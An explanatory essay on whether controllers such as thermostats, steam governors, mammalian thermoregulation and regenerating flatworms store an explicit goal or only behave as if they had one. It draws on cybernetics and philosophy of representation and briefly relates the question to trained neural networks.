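# Does a controller represent its goal, or only behave as if it had one?

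## What is the difference between having a control function and having a goal?

A controller is a system that senses some quantity and acts on it. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls, autopilots and the organs that hold a mammal's temperature steady. People usually describe such systems by the result they produce, saying that a thermostat "is trying to" keep the room at 20 degrees. Engineers, philosophers and, more recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks have asked what such descriptions mean. The controller may have an internal state that stands for 20 degrees and use that state to select its actions, or it may contain only a rule for turning readings into actions, whose effect is to bring the room to 20 degrees.

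In control engineering, the thing under control, here a room with its heater, is called the plant. The value the controller brings it towards is the target, or setpoint. The error is the target minus the sensed temperature, and a signal that carries this difference is an error signal. Feedback is the loop in which the controller's output changes the room, the room changes the next reading, and the reading changes the next output. Feedback is negative when the loop counteracts the error, so that a cold room gets more heat and a hot one less. The control function, which AI researchers call a policy, is the rule that maps readings, and any memory the controller has, to outputs.

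*When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes a digital thermostat that stores the room temperature as one pattern of bits and the set temperature as another, subtracts, and calculates the voltage needed to reduce the difference. Anyone with the circuit diagram could find where the target is stored, but a controller can do the same job without an identifiable part that stores its target.

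### Two controllers with the same behaviour

Let y be the sensed temperature and u the heat that the controller calls for, with negative values meaning cooling. Controller A computes

u = k(r − y), with r = 20 and k = 2.

It keeps r in one memory cell and k in another, subtracts the reading from r, and multiplies by k. Controller B computes

u = 40 − 2y.

Controller A stores the numbers 20 and 2, and at a temperature of T degrees it calls for 2 × (20 − T) units of heat. Controller B stores 40 and 2, and calls for 40 − 2T. Both call for 4 units of heat at 18 degrees, none at 20, and 6 units of cooling at 23. Multiplying out A's formula gives B's, so they agree at every other temperature too. But only A stores the number 20, which is the ratio of 40 to 2, and no part of B does that division.

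Suppose we open both boxes and double the coefficient on the sensed temperature. In A that coefficient is k, so A becomes u = 4(20 − y). It reacts twice as strongly, but its output still falls to zero at 20, so it remains a 20-degree controller. B becomes u = 40 − 4y. Its output now falls to zero at 10, so it has become a 10-degree controller.

The controllers also differ when a technician changes the target. To get 22 degrees from the original A, the technician replaces 20 with 22. To get it from the original B, the technician has to know that the constant must equal the coefficient times the new target, and then calculate 44, which is correct only if nobody has changed the coefficient. The two controllers respond the same way to any input, so the difference between them shows only when someone changes their parts.

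The difference between A and B lies in their hardware, not their algebra, since 2(20 − y) and 40 − 2y are the same function. It depends on which quantities have a part of their own and which other parts use it. If B had a linkage that always scaled the 40 and the 2 together, doubling the 2 would have left its zero at 20. Roughly, a target is explicit when an identifiable internal state carries it and other parts of the system use that state, and implicit when only the structure of the whole system determines it. By that standard, A's target is explicit and B's is implicit.

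B's designer may well have had a goal of 20 degrees, chosen a coefficient of 2, multiplied them, and wired in the resulting 40. B does not use the goal itself while running. A control function of this kind is a compiled policy. Such devices may not be unusual. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, observes in the 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* that actual thermostats do represent their target temperature, but that similar devices, in which many sensors drive many actuators in complicated ways, may have no single place where the target is represented.

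An observer outside the box also cannot assume that the temperature at which the room settles is A's stored target, because the two can differ. Suppose the room loses half a unit of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the street, and the street is at 10 degrees. The temperature stops changing when heat in equals heat out, 2(20 − y) = 0.5(y − 10), which gives y = 18. Both original controllers therefore hold this room at 18 degrees, a number that neither of them contains. Engineers usually correct the shortfall by adding a term that accumulates past error.

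### Purpose defined from the outside

The best-known attempt to define purpose for machines excluded their internal workings on principle. It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's work on a predictor for anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between an actual and an intended state, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Governors and thermostats had long existed, but the claim that one analysis could cover machines, animals and people was new.

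In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying an object only through its outputs and their relation to its inputs. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement is not directed to a final condition. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that the observer interprets as its purpose.

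Controllers A and B pass this test equally. B never computes an error, but its output is still proportional to the distance from 20, and the definition depends only on the output. The 1943 paper therefore defined a kind of control function. Its method excludes the question of whether a goal representation underlies that function.

The paper's case for taking purpose seriously rests on a claim about what happens inside the agent, although its formal definition of purpose doesn't use that claim. In the paper's example, a person who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose and the muscles follow, while an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex produces the movement without the purpose. This is close to the view that a purpose is a separate state upstream of the movement, as r is upstream of u in Controller A.

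Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), which criticized the essay almost term by term. Nahas's *Organisms as Agents* (2025) sets out the main counterexamples. A knight can seek the Holy Grail although there is no Grail for the knight's behaviour to be correlated with. A growing organism develops towards an adult form that does not exist yet. The torpedo's aim is better described as the destruction of the ship than as the ship. The definition is also too broad, because a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January has reached a final condition, and a roulette wheel with a weight on one side reaches one on every spin.

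The clock and the roulette wheel are objections only to the broad definition of purpose, because neither is controlled by its error. Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener eventually accepted the weighted roulette wheel, along with the compass needle, as passive purposeful behaviour. The Grail is a much harder objection to answer, because Rosenblueth and colleagues held that reaching a goal requires signals from the goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a cold house raises the same difficulty. Nothing in the house is at 20 degrees, so nothing at 20 degrees can send a signal. The reading comes from the room at its current temperature, so the 20 has to come from the controller, whether from a memory cell or from the ratio of two other numbers.

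In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor of the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener still held that a purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act". Their example, which the book chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph, is a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls is driving. It probably makes no difference to the man on the road, but it matters to a mechanic who has to make the car stop chasing him by changing one part, because the mechanic needs to know whether there is a part that holds the target.

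Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, judged that critics such as Taylor had mainly attacked the "black box" assumption and the word "teleological", while both camps accepted the notion of feedback more or less on intuition. That seems right, and feedback was never really the issue, since A and B have the same feedback loop.

Ralph Barton Perry, a Harvard philosopher, had come closer to the missing ingredient in 1917, when he considered the thermostat and hesitated to call it purposive. By Nahas's account, Perry granted that a thermostat's response offsets a change in the room but saw no sense in adding that the response occurs *in order to* offset it. Perry thought talk of means and ends became appropriate with an animal that learns by trial, because something in the animal stays fixed while its actions vary, keeps the attempts going and determines what counts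 as success. Perry was asking for both a standing goal and a process that tries out alternatives, but a system can have one without the other.

### Goal, world model and search

A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome to be achieved and that the system uses to select actions. A world model is internal information about how the environment behaves and how actions affect it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it more precisely as any approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Search means generating several possible actions or plans and using some evaluation to choose among them. Writers often conflate the three because the systems that first come to mind, people and chess programs, have all of them.

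Controller A has a goal representation and, on any ordinary understanding, nothing else. It performs one subtraction and one multiplication, predicts nothing and compares no alternatives. Whether it has a world model, however, depends on the definition. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) counts even a simple on/off thermostat as containing a very compressed model, because the thermostat's rule reflects facts about the world, such as that heating raises the temperature. This definition requires only that the regulator and the world share some information. The same thermostat fails a stricter engineering standard, which requires an internal copy of the process that generates the targets and disturbances it must deal with. Controller A also fails the stricter standard but meets the looser one, since the sign of its k is correct only in a world where heaters warm rooms. If that counts as a world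 model, B has the same one, so having a world model cannot be what separates A from B.

A program that holds the rules of chess and returns the position resulting from any legal move is a world model on its own. It contains everything about what actions do in chess, and it works out the result of a blunder as readily as that of a winning move. The wartime predictor is nearly another case, although it modelled the aircraft's path and not the effects of its own outputs. It forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it, while the aim of hitting the aircraft belonged to the people who built the device and the guns it was meant to serve. Rosenblueth and colleagues made the same distinction when they divided feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to.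 Both behave purposefully by their definition, but the cat also has a model.

Clear examples of search alone are hard to find. Natural selection is the best candidate, since it produces variants and keeps some of them without a stored description of a successful animal or a model of the environment. Demski describes it as "evaluating" genetic code by seeing what survives, and the quotation marks are apt because the evaluation consists of some variants dying. But natural selection is a process spread over a population, not a device that could be opened and inspected. There seems to be no interesting example within a single machine, because a machine must rank options to choose among them, and a standard for ranking is close to being a goal representation. A program that lists its possible actions and takes the first in alphabetical order does formally search without a goal, but it has no obvious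 use.

Mixed cases are easier to find. A guided missile could track its target with a simple world model and steer by fixed formulas, which would give it a goal and a model without search, although Demski is not sure that real missiles work this way. Chess programs consider many moves and evaluate each, so they have all three. A mesa-optimizer is by definition a trained model that represents an objective internally and searches for options that score high on it. The two-controller example concerns only goal representation, so it doesn't help decide whether a system has a model or searches.

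### Controllers that nobody wrote

Search can also happen before a controller exists and produce it, which is how people now make most complicated controllers. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called its weights. The intermediate numbers it computes between input and output are called its activations. Training consists of running the network on examples, scoring the outputs, and adjusting the weights a little at a time in whatever direction improves the score. Because the network's makers write the scoring rule and leave the weights to the training procedure, nobody writes a goal into the network by hand.

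If we record a few days of Controller A's readings and outputs and train a network with one weight and one constant to reproduce them, training will arrive at a weight of −2 and a constant of 40, which is Controller B. The network copies Controller A's outputs perfectly, but it has no part that could store the 20 that Controller A contains.

A large network can compute many thousands of intermediate quantities, and one of them could come to play the role that r plays in Controller A. A score that depends only on outputs cannot determine whether this happens, because A and B would score the same. The network's structure, the variety of its training tasks and the details of the training procedure may all affect the outcome. To find out which kind of controller training has produced, someone has to change a part inside the network and see where the output goes to zero, as the technician did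 with the two thermostats.

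## Where is the target in a thermostat, a steam governor or a warm body?

Controllers A and B were formulas. Real controllers work with metal, water or nerve cells, and it is not obvious what, if anything, serves as r in them. In an old-fashioned wall thermostat, for example, the sensor is a bimetal strip, made of two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, joined face to face. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends further as the room gets warmer. As the room cools, the strip bends back until its free end touches an electrical contact, which closes a circuit and turns on the heater.

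Turning the dial moves the contact or, in some models, the mount that holds the strip. Suppose the tip of the strip moves 0.2 millimetres per degree, and the dial puts the contact 2 millimetres from where the tip would be at 10 degrees. As the strip cools, it touches the contact at 20 degrees. Moving the contact out to 2.4 millimetres raises that temperature to 22 degrees.

By the rough standard for explicitness, this thermostat has an explicit target, which it stores as a distance. That distance is set by the position of the contact, an identifiable part that the strip's tip meets. Moving the contact changes the target and nothing else. The numbers printed on the dial don't affect the mechanism. If someone refits the dial's face a few degrees askew, the room stays as warm as before, though the household will misread the setting.

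That distance of 2 millimetres corresponds to 20 degrees only with this particular strip. With a strip that moves 0.4 millimetres per degree, it would correspond to 15. This looks like the weakness of Controller B, whose target moved when someone changed a coefficient, but a digital thermostat has much the same weakness. When set to 20, it will keep the house at 18 if its sensor reads two degrees too high. The strip is the bimetal thermostat's sensor, so swapping it is equivalent to miscalibrating the digital thermostat's sensor.

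So *Selection vs Control* seems right that actual thermostats represent their target, even when they contain no electronics. Digital and mechanical thermostats differ more in what else can use the target. A digital thermostat can show its stored number on a screen or lower it at night on a schedule, whereas in a mechanical one only the strip uses the target, by touching the contact. Like the two-controller example, both devices are evidence only about goals, not about world models or search.

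### The steam governor

James Watt's centrifugal governor, from the late eighteenth century, keeps a steam engine turning at a nearly constant speed while the fire and the load vary. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle. Two hinged arms with heavy balls at their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the valve that admits steam. If the engine speeds up, the arms rise and the valve closes a little, so less steam reaches the piston. If the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

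The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the steam governor famous among cognitive scientists with *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). According to *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021), he wanted the governor to be for the dynamical view of the mind what the Turing machine is for the computational view. Van Gelder imagined a computer doing the same job. It would measure the flywheel's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Each step would pass the next a symbol that stands for something. The real governor works very well without any such steps or symbols.

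Van Gelder gave four arguments against the obvious reply that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. The angle correlates with the speed, but many things correlate without one representing the other. Calling the angle a representation adds nothing to the equations that already explain the motion. The correlation is exact only when the engine has settled, because the arms lag behind a changing speed. The arms and the speed also affect each other at every moment, a relationship he thought too subtle for the notion of representation to capture.

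William Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) defends the obvious reply to van Gelder, that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed. The spindle and arms are there because the valve has to respond to the speed, and the arms supply the speed in a form that can move a valve. So the arms stand in for the speed, and the valve uses them because they do. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), by a psychology blogger who had endorsed van Gelder's argument for years, accepts this reply.

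Bechtel seems to have the stronger argument, at least if a representation is just a part that carries information which another part uses. The lag is a weak objection. A thermometer just moved from hot water to cold also lags, and people still say it gives a reading, though a wrong one. Brandon Towl makes a similar point in a comment on the blog post *Feedback Control without Information Processing*. Towl suggests that whatever can represent can also misrepresent, and a toilet float that sticks before the tank is full seems to misrepresent the water level.

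*Representation in Dynamical Systems* attributes the remaining discomfort to the way all the governor's parts act on each other by force. The arms push the valve rather than send it a signal. This differs from a computer, but it is hard to see why the difference should matter. Engineers can have the arms move a small pilot valve instead, which releases high-pressure oil to move the large one. It would be odd if adding the oil supply made the arms represent the speed when they had not done so before.

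Most of this dispute is about whether the governor represents the engine's current speed. Where the target speed lies is a separate matter, and the physics makes it fairly easy to work out. If the arms hinge on the spindle's axis and the linkage weighs little, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical where

cos θ = g / (lω²).

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of an arm and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Arms 30 centimetres long hang at 45 degrees when the spindle makes about 65 turns a minute, and at 60 degrees when it makes about 77. If the load requires a half-open valve, and the linkage half-opens the valve when the arms hang at 45 degrees, the spindle will settle at about 65 turns a minute.

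No part of the governor stores that number, so the target is implicit, as it is in Controller B. A longer rod in the linkage, which half-opens the valve at 60 degrees, raises the speed from 65 to 77. With the original rod, doubling the length of the arms lowers the speed to 46. The speed also depends on the load, because a heavier load needs a wider valve opening, which means lower arms and a slower engine.

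A screw that adjusts the length of the rod would give the governor's target a place of its own. An operator could then set the speed by turning one part, much as a thermostat's dial sets the temperature. Aircraft propeller governors already have a similar part. The pilot's lever compresses a spring that pushes against spinning weights, and the amount of compression determines the speed. Neither the screw nor the spring adds a symbol or a calculation, and the parts still work by pushing on each other. Bechtel and van Gelder disagree about whether the governor's arms represent the engine's speed, but either view is compatible with the governor having an explicit target or lacking one. Van Gelder's imaginary computer did have a place for the desired speed, in its comparison step, but the replies mostly didn't discuss it.

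Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, used active inference to describe the governor as if it made predictions. Active inference is a mathematical framework that treats perception and action as ways of reducing the difference between predicted and actual sensations. They wrote a model of a steam engine and derived the governor's behaviour from it as a reduction of prediction errors. But they concluded that the model belongs to the observer who writes the equations, and that a framework that fits virtually any feedback device may not explain much about minds.

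*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) makes this point about world models by distinguishing being a model from having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, but it does not have a model in the way that a brain does when it uses one to predict its sensations. The commentary proposes that saying a system has a model is warranted if it leads to predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. The governor appears to fail this test, because anyone who knows its dimensions can already calculate what it will do. The distinction also applies to targets. Without the adjusting screw, the device is a 65-turn governor, but it does not have 65 turns as its target.

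### Body temperature

Living things are harder to separate into parts. *Selection vs Control* describes plants as very complex thermostats with no apparent explicit target, but physiologists long thought that mammals had one. In *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025) recount how James Hardy and others brought control theory into the field in the 1960s. In the model that followed, a single master controller in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, compared body temperature with a reference value and triggered sweating, shivering and other responses to correct any difference.

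Some evidence supported the idea. Changing the temperature of the hypothalamus by about one degree can set off the full range of automatic responses to heat or cold. Some neurons there fire faster as they warm up, while others fire at the same rate whatever their temperature. The steady signal from the second kind seemed well suited to be a reference value. The system would then be an example of Controller A, with that signal as r.

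Andrej Romanovsky rejected this picture. In *Thermoregulation* (2007), he proposed that each response has its own loop, with its own combination of temperature sensors and its own nerve pathway to the muscles, glands or blood vessels it drives. Each loop becomes active when the temperatures at its sensors cross a threshold, so no part of the brain has to compute an overall body temperature or compare it with anything. The loops coordinate because they share a body. When one warms the blood, it changes how far the others are from their thresholds. Romanovsky calls the resulting temperature a balance point, and *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* compares it to a cane held up by several ropes.

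Mitchell and colleagues use a water tank to show that this kind of regulation is possible. One float opens an outlet valve when the water rises, and another opens an inlet valve when it falls. If water keeps pouring in, the level rises until the outlet is open wide enough for the outflow to match the inflow, and then stays there. If the tank leaks, the water settles at a lower level. Nothing in the tank sets a target level, and a longer or shorter lever changes where the water settles.

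The tank shows only that a body could do without a reference value, not that it does. The case against a master controller therefore depends on physiology, and several findings count against it:

- Hypothalamic temperature cannot be the only thing under control. Mitchell and colleagues cite unrestrained pigs whose hypothalamic temperature often drifted by a full degree without any apparent response, although experimental changes of a few tenths of a degree can provoke one.
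- In goats, experimenters controlled the temperatures of the brain and the trunk separately and found that the two contribute about equally to heat production and to cooling by evaporation.
- Romanovsky reports that rats with damage to the main temperature-sensitive part of the hypothalamus still seek warmth or cold, although their automatic responses suffer.
- Nobody has found the coordinating network that the older model requires.

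Fever used to be the best argument for a stored target. A feverish person whose temperature is 38 degrees may shiver and ask for another blanket, which makes sense if something has reset the target from 37 degrees to 39. The separate-loop account can also explain this if the illness raises the thresholds of several loops at once, so that a sick animal shivers at temperatures that would normally make it sweat or pant. Fever therefore shows that the body's settings can change, but not whether there is one setting or several.

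A case where the thresholds shift by different amounts could decide between the accounts, because one stored number could not produce both changes. Romanovsky points to endotoxin shock, a severe reaction to bacterial toxins. In rats with this condition, the hypothalamic temperature at which they start producing extra heat falls by about two degrees, while the temperature at which they widen the blood vessels of the tail to lose heat falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all.

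Critics answer that an animal in shock has to keep its blood vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it cannot widen them to cool itself, whatever the target is. Romanovsky replies that the reason does not matter as long as the thresholds can move independently. But a single target with an emergency override for the blood vessels would produce the same readings. The shock experiment is more convincing alongside the anatomical evidence that the loops run through different nerve pathways.

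The only target left is a set of thresholds, and physiologists disagree about what to call them. Romanovsky would drop the term "set-point" because readers inevitably associate it with a central reference signal. Mitchell and colleagues would keep it for the temperature at which an individual response begins. On their definition, a warm-blooded animal never settles at its set-point. Its metabolism always produces heat, so at least one cooling response must always be running, and that response would stop if the body cooled to the response's threshold. The temperature at which the body settles depends on the load, as did the 18 degrees at which both original controllers held a leaky room.

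Reviews still differ on this. *Fundamental Concepts of Human Thermoregulation and Adaptation to Heat* describes a set-point that works through a "thermostat" in the hypothalamus, while *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* warns that the term misleads if it suggests a single fixed target. The evidence favours the second view, at least for a whole-body target.

The individual thresholds may not be stored targets either. In a model by Shigeo Kobayashi and colleagues, which Romanovsky largely adopts, each sensory neuron fires when its own temperature crosses a threshold, and its connections carry the signal to a muscle or gland. In this model, the threshold depends on the neuron's own properties, including the temperature-sensitive channels in its membrane, and no other part compares a reading with it. The threshold is therefore more like the dimensions of Watt's governor than the contact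 in a thermostat.

Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless write that the separate responses serve a common goal, thermal equilibrium, in which the body neither gains nor loses heat overall. Equilibrium can't be the whole goal, because a stone in the sun also warms up until it loses as much heat as it gains. A mammal differs from the stone because it reaches equilibrium within a narrow range of temperatures, and the thresholds determine that range. "Common goal" is a reasonable description of what the loops achieve together, but it does not identify a goal representation.

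An observer who could only take temperatures might pick the wrong variable, because the steadiest temperature in a body is not necessarily the one the body regulates. Mitchell and colleagues describe an insulated flask in a thermostat-controlled water bath. The thermostat senses only the bath, but the temperature of the water in the flask varies less.

### The flatworms that regrow two heads

Some biologists believe that animals store a target for their body shape, and that an experimenter can rewrite it. Their best-known evidence comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. A piece cut from the middle normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back, then stops growing. Michael Levin's group at Tufts University calls the shape at which growth stops the "target morphology". Levin's later essay *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls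 it a setpoint that experience can rewrite without changing the underlying hardware.

In the main experiment of *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical *Dugesia japonica* worms. They kept the middle pieces for three days in a solution of octanol, which blocks gap junctions, the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange ions. This partly breaks up the electrical network that joins the cells. They then moved the pieces to plain water and counted heads on day 21. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25 percent had grown a head at each end, 72 percent looked normal, and the rest had no eyes.

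The researchers then cut the worms again without any drug. All 100 of the two-headed worms grew two heads again, although octanol leaves the tissue within a day. The researchers had at first assumed that the drug had failed to affect the worms that looked normal. But when they cut 155 of these in plain water, up to eight weeks after the original operation, 23 percent grew two heads, which untreated pieces of that size never do.

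Something in the normal-looking worms had therefore changed. Their tails matched those of untreated worms in the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails and in the distribution of dividing stem cells, but a voltage-sensitive dye revealed a difference. In an untreated worm, head cells are depolarized relative to tail cells, which means that the inside of each cell is less negative compared with the outside. Worms that later grew two heads also had a depolarized region at the tail end.

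To test whether the voltage mattered, the team cut two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080, a drug that makes the inside of planarian cells more negative. Of 102 treated worms, 34 percent grew back with one head and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 controls stayed two-headed. Among the normal-looking worms, the same drug reduced the share that later grew two heads to 1 percent.

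This is far better evidence than watching a worm regrow its usual shape. The researchers found an internal difference that went along with a different outcome, changed the voltage, and got lasting changes in what the worms grew. This resembles what the technician did with the two thermostats. It falls short of retargeting, which means changing what a system pursues by editing only its goal representation, because the drug bathes the whole animal. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that the same drug can leave ordinary worms with no head at all, so it might be expected to remove one from a two-headed worm. It is harder to explain why the second head did not return after the drug was gone.

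The voltage pattern may not be a stored goal. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* compares the worms to bar magnets. A magnet cut in half becomes two magnets, each with a north and a south pole, although no magnet contains a plan of a magnet. If each half of a two-headed worm similarly keeps a built-in direction, pointing outwards, both wounds will grow heads however often someone cuts the worm. The worms could therefore keep regrowing two heads without storing a picture of a two-headed worm. This explanation fits the normal-looking worms less well, because their bodies seem to point the usual way.

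Genes also complicate the answer. *An insight into planarian regeneration* describes the Wnt pathway, a chain of chemical signals between and within cells, as the key regulator of whether tissue becomes head or tail. Silencing one gene in that pathway makes worms grow heads at any wound. Durant and colleagues think voltage acts upstream of such genes, and argue that current molecular models do not explain why the change persists through repeated cutting. They concede that genes they did not examine might distinguish the altered worms, and that their dye reached only the outermost layers of cells.

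The voltage also doesn't seem to contain a description of what grows, but it could still be a target. In related work on frogs, a change in voltage caused tadpoles to regrow legs complete with toes, but Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* notes that the change contained no information about those structures. The Levin Lab calls its interventions "low-complexity triggers" that activate routines the cells already have. A target can be this simple as long as the rest of the system uses it as a target, just as the 20 in a thermostat contains no information about furnaces.

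The proportions are harder to reconcile with a stored goal. If the drug had written "two heads" into the worms, it is strange that only a quarter of them act on it each time. In Durant and colleagues' own model, a signal running from head to tail normally keeps the body plan in order. The drug disrupts that signal, and head-making and tail-making processes then compete at the wound, with a partly random result. On this account, the treatment damages an existing control rather than writing a new target. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that the same drug makes another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, regrow heads that resemble those of other species, again at random. That looks more like a system that can settle into any of several stable states after a disturbance than one that is following an instruction.

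The normal-looking worms pose another problem for the idea of a stored target. A thermostat set to 22 in a room at 20 turns on the heater at once because the setting and the reading differ. If these worms had a stored target of two heads, their one-headed bodies would have been in error the whole time, yet they lived for up to eight weeks without growing a second head, and the change showed only after they were cut. The voltage pattern apparently influences what grows from a wound, but nobody has shown that the worm compares its present shape with that pattern.

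## What would make a goal representation explicit?

If a target is explicit when an identifiable internal state carries it and other parts of the system use that state, we still need to say what counts as an "identifiable state" and what counts as "use". Controller B's target depended on two numbers, and it is debatable whether a pair of numbers is an identifiable state. Almost everything inside a working machine affects something else, so "use" could cover almost any state. Philosophers of cognitive science have tried to define both terms more precisely, though usually for knowledge rather than goals. Their best-known example is a flaw in a chess program.

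### The queen that came out too early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a chess programmer say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett wrote that the program contained many explicit representations, but none that meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". He still thought the description was legitimate, in keeping with what he called the intentional stance. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, identified several things that could be going on inside such a program.

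A chess program might have a rule that tells it, in certain positions, to adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. Early in the game that piece is the queen, so the running program constructs the goal "deploy the queen" although no line of its code mentions queens. Cummins sets this case aside as boring, since the running system simply has the goal. The case is more interesting to anyone inspecting a neural network, because a goal that nobody can find in the weights might still appear in the activations.

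A chess program's code might contain a direct instruction to bring the queen out early. Cummins denies that even this program believes it should do so, and attributes the belief to the programmer. The program represents the positions of the pieces, which it stores and uses later, but it merely executes the instruction, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, then stretch".

The flaw could also come from the order in which the program checks its pieces. Suppose it starts with the lowest-rated piece and moves on to the next whenever it finds no good enough move. If its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, it will go through the lesser pieces too quickly and reach the queen.

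Finally, the cause might lie partly outside the program. Its tactics for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents can regularly force it to protect its knights with the queen. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out is then really the opponent's goal, and compares the case to directions for reaching a house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." Someone who follows them will get there, but nobody could work out the address from them without the streets or a map. If the station wagon has moved, the visitor may end up at the bus depot. Similarly, the 18 degrees at which both thermostats held a leaky room depended on the street outside as well as on the controller.

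An opponent would see the program bring its queen out early in all of these cases, but only the program that constructs the goal while running has a representation of it. Dennett himself draws the distinctions a little differently. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) explains that, in his terms, a system represents something explicitly when it physically stores a representation that it can interpret and use. It represents implicitly whatever follows logically from its explicit representations. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A system represents something tacitly when the representation is built into how the system works. A pocket calculator answers 4 to 2 + 2 because engineers arranged its circuits to conform to arithmetic, whereas a calculator that used a lookup table would store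 the same sum explicitly.

In these terms, Controller B's target is tacit rather than implicit. The number 20 follows from 40 and 2 only given the rule that combines them, and B executes that rule without storing it. Most other writers use "implicit" for anything determined only by the structure of the whole, including Dennett's tacit cases.

### How quickly a system can use what it stores

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended a stricter view, which Steiner (2005) calls classical in *Mental Explicitness*. On this view, information is explicit when the form of a distinct physical symbol encodes it, as with a written word. David Kirsh objected in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that this view relies too heavily on the example of words on a page, which have a definite location, keep their meaning when moved, and can be understood at a glance. Kirsh wrote that explicitness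 instead concerns "how quickly information can be accessed, retrieved" or otherwise used.

In Kirsh's example, "the fifth root of 3125" picks out the number 5 less explicitly than the numeral does, because the reader has to work out the root. How much work that takes depends on the reader, and someone who has memorised the powers of five has hardly any to do. Controller B's target is in a similar form. A computer that could divide would recover it at once from the 40 and the 2, which makes the target nearly explicit for that computer, but B cannot divide and so cannot recover it.

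The philosopher Andy Clark developed this into two scales, which measure how easily a system can use a piece of information and in how many ways. The contact in a bimetal thermostat and the stored number in a digital one are both easy to use, but the number can be used in more ways.

Steiner finds ready usability both too generous and too strict as a test of explicitness. A neural network easily uses much of the information in its weights, so Kirsh's followers have to call that information explicit even where one set of weights holds many facts at once and no fact has its own carrier. They also have to deny that anything inside a sealed-off part of the mind, such as an early stage of vision, is explicit if the rest of the mind cannot reach it. Steiner instead requires a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the content at that moment. The structure need not have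 its own patch of the brain. One neuron can help carry many contents, as long as no two contents have exactly the same set of neurons as their carrier. As a middle way, *Explicitness with psychological ground* keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a continuous dimension.

The structural requirement is worth keeping for goals for a practical reason: a repairer who wants to change what a controller pursues needs a structure to modify. But structure is not enough either. A manufacturer could engrave "20" on a plate inside a thermostat's case. The number would be distinct, permanent and easy to read, but it would have no effect on the room's temperature.

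### The job of a representation

The engraved plate lacks a job. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain how the state functions as one in that system, and how its content is relevant to what the state does. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. If a biologist called an organ a pump but explained that it worked by absorbing a chemical, we would say the biologist had described a sponge. In Ramsey's view, many theories of the mind make the same mistake, because the states they call representations are only links in a chain of causes.

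A loose definition of representation can include things that aren't representations. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey points out that what digestion does with a cold beer depends on what else the drinker has eaten, so by this definition the beer designates that other food.

How a state serves as a representation is also a separate question from where its content comes from. A compass needle carries information about north because magnetism turns it, but it serves as a representation because somebody steers by it. Nobody inside a machine or a brain reads its states, so the theorist has to find another part that uses the state in a recognisably similar way.

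Spitzer's standard is weaker. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, Spitzer requires only that a state carry information and have the function of carrying it. Spitzer holds that a calculator's circuits meet both conditions because they carry information about how to do arithmetic and engineers designed them to carry it. By the same reasoning, Watt's governor tacitly represents how to run an engine, and Controller B how to keep a room at 20 degrees. This standard may suit Spitzer's purpose, which was to persuade AI researchers to build skills into the architecture of their systems, but it means that nearly every controller represents its goal. Ramsey complains that such a standard makes it almost impossible to state a purely mechanical account of the mind. It would also make it almost impossible to describe a controller that only behaves as if it had a goal, so Ramsey's stricter demand is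 more useful here.

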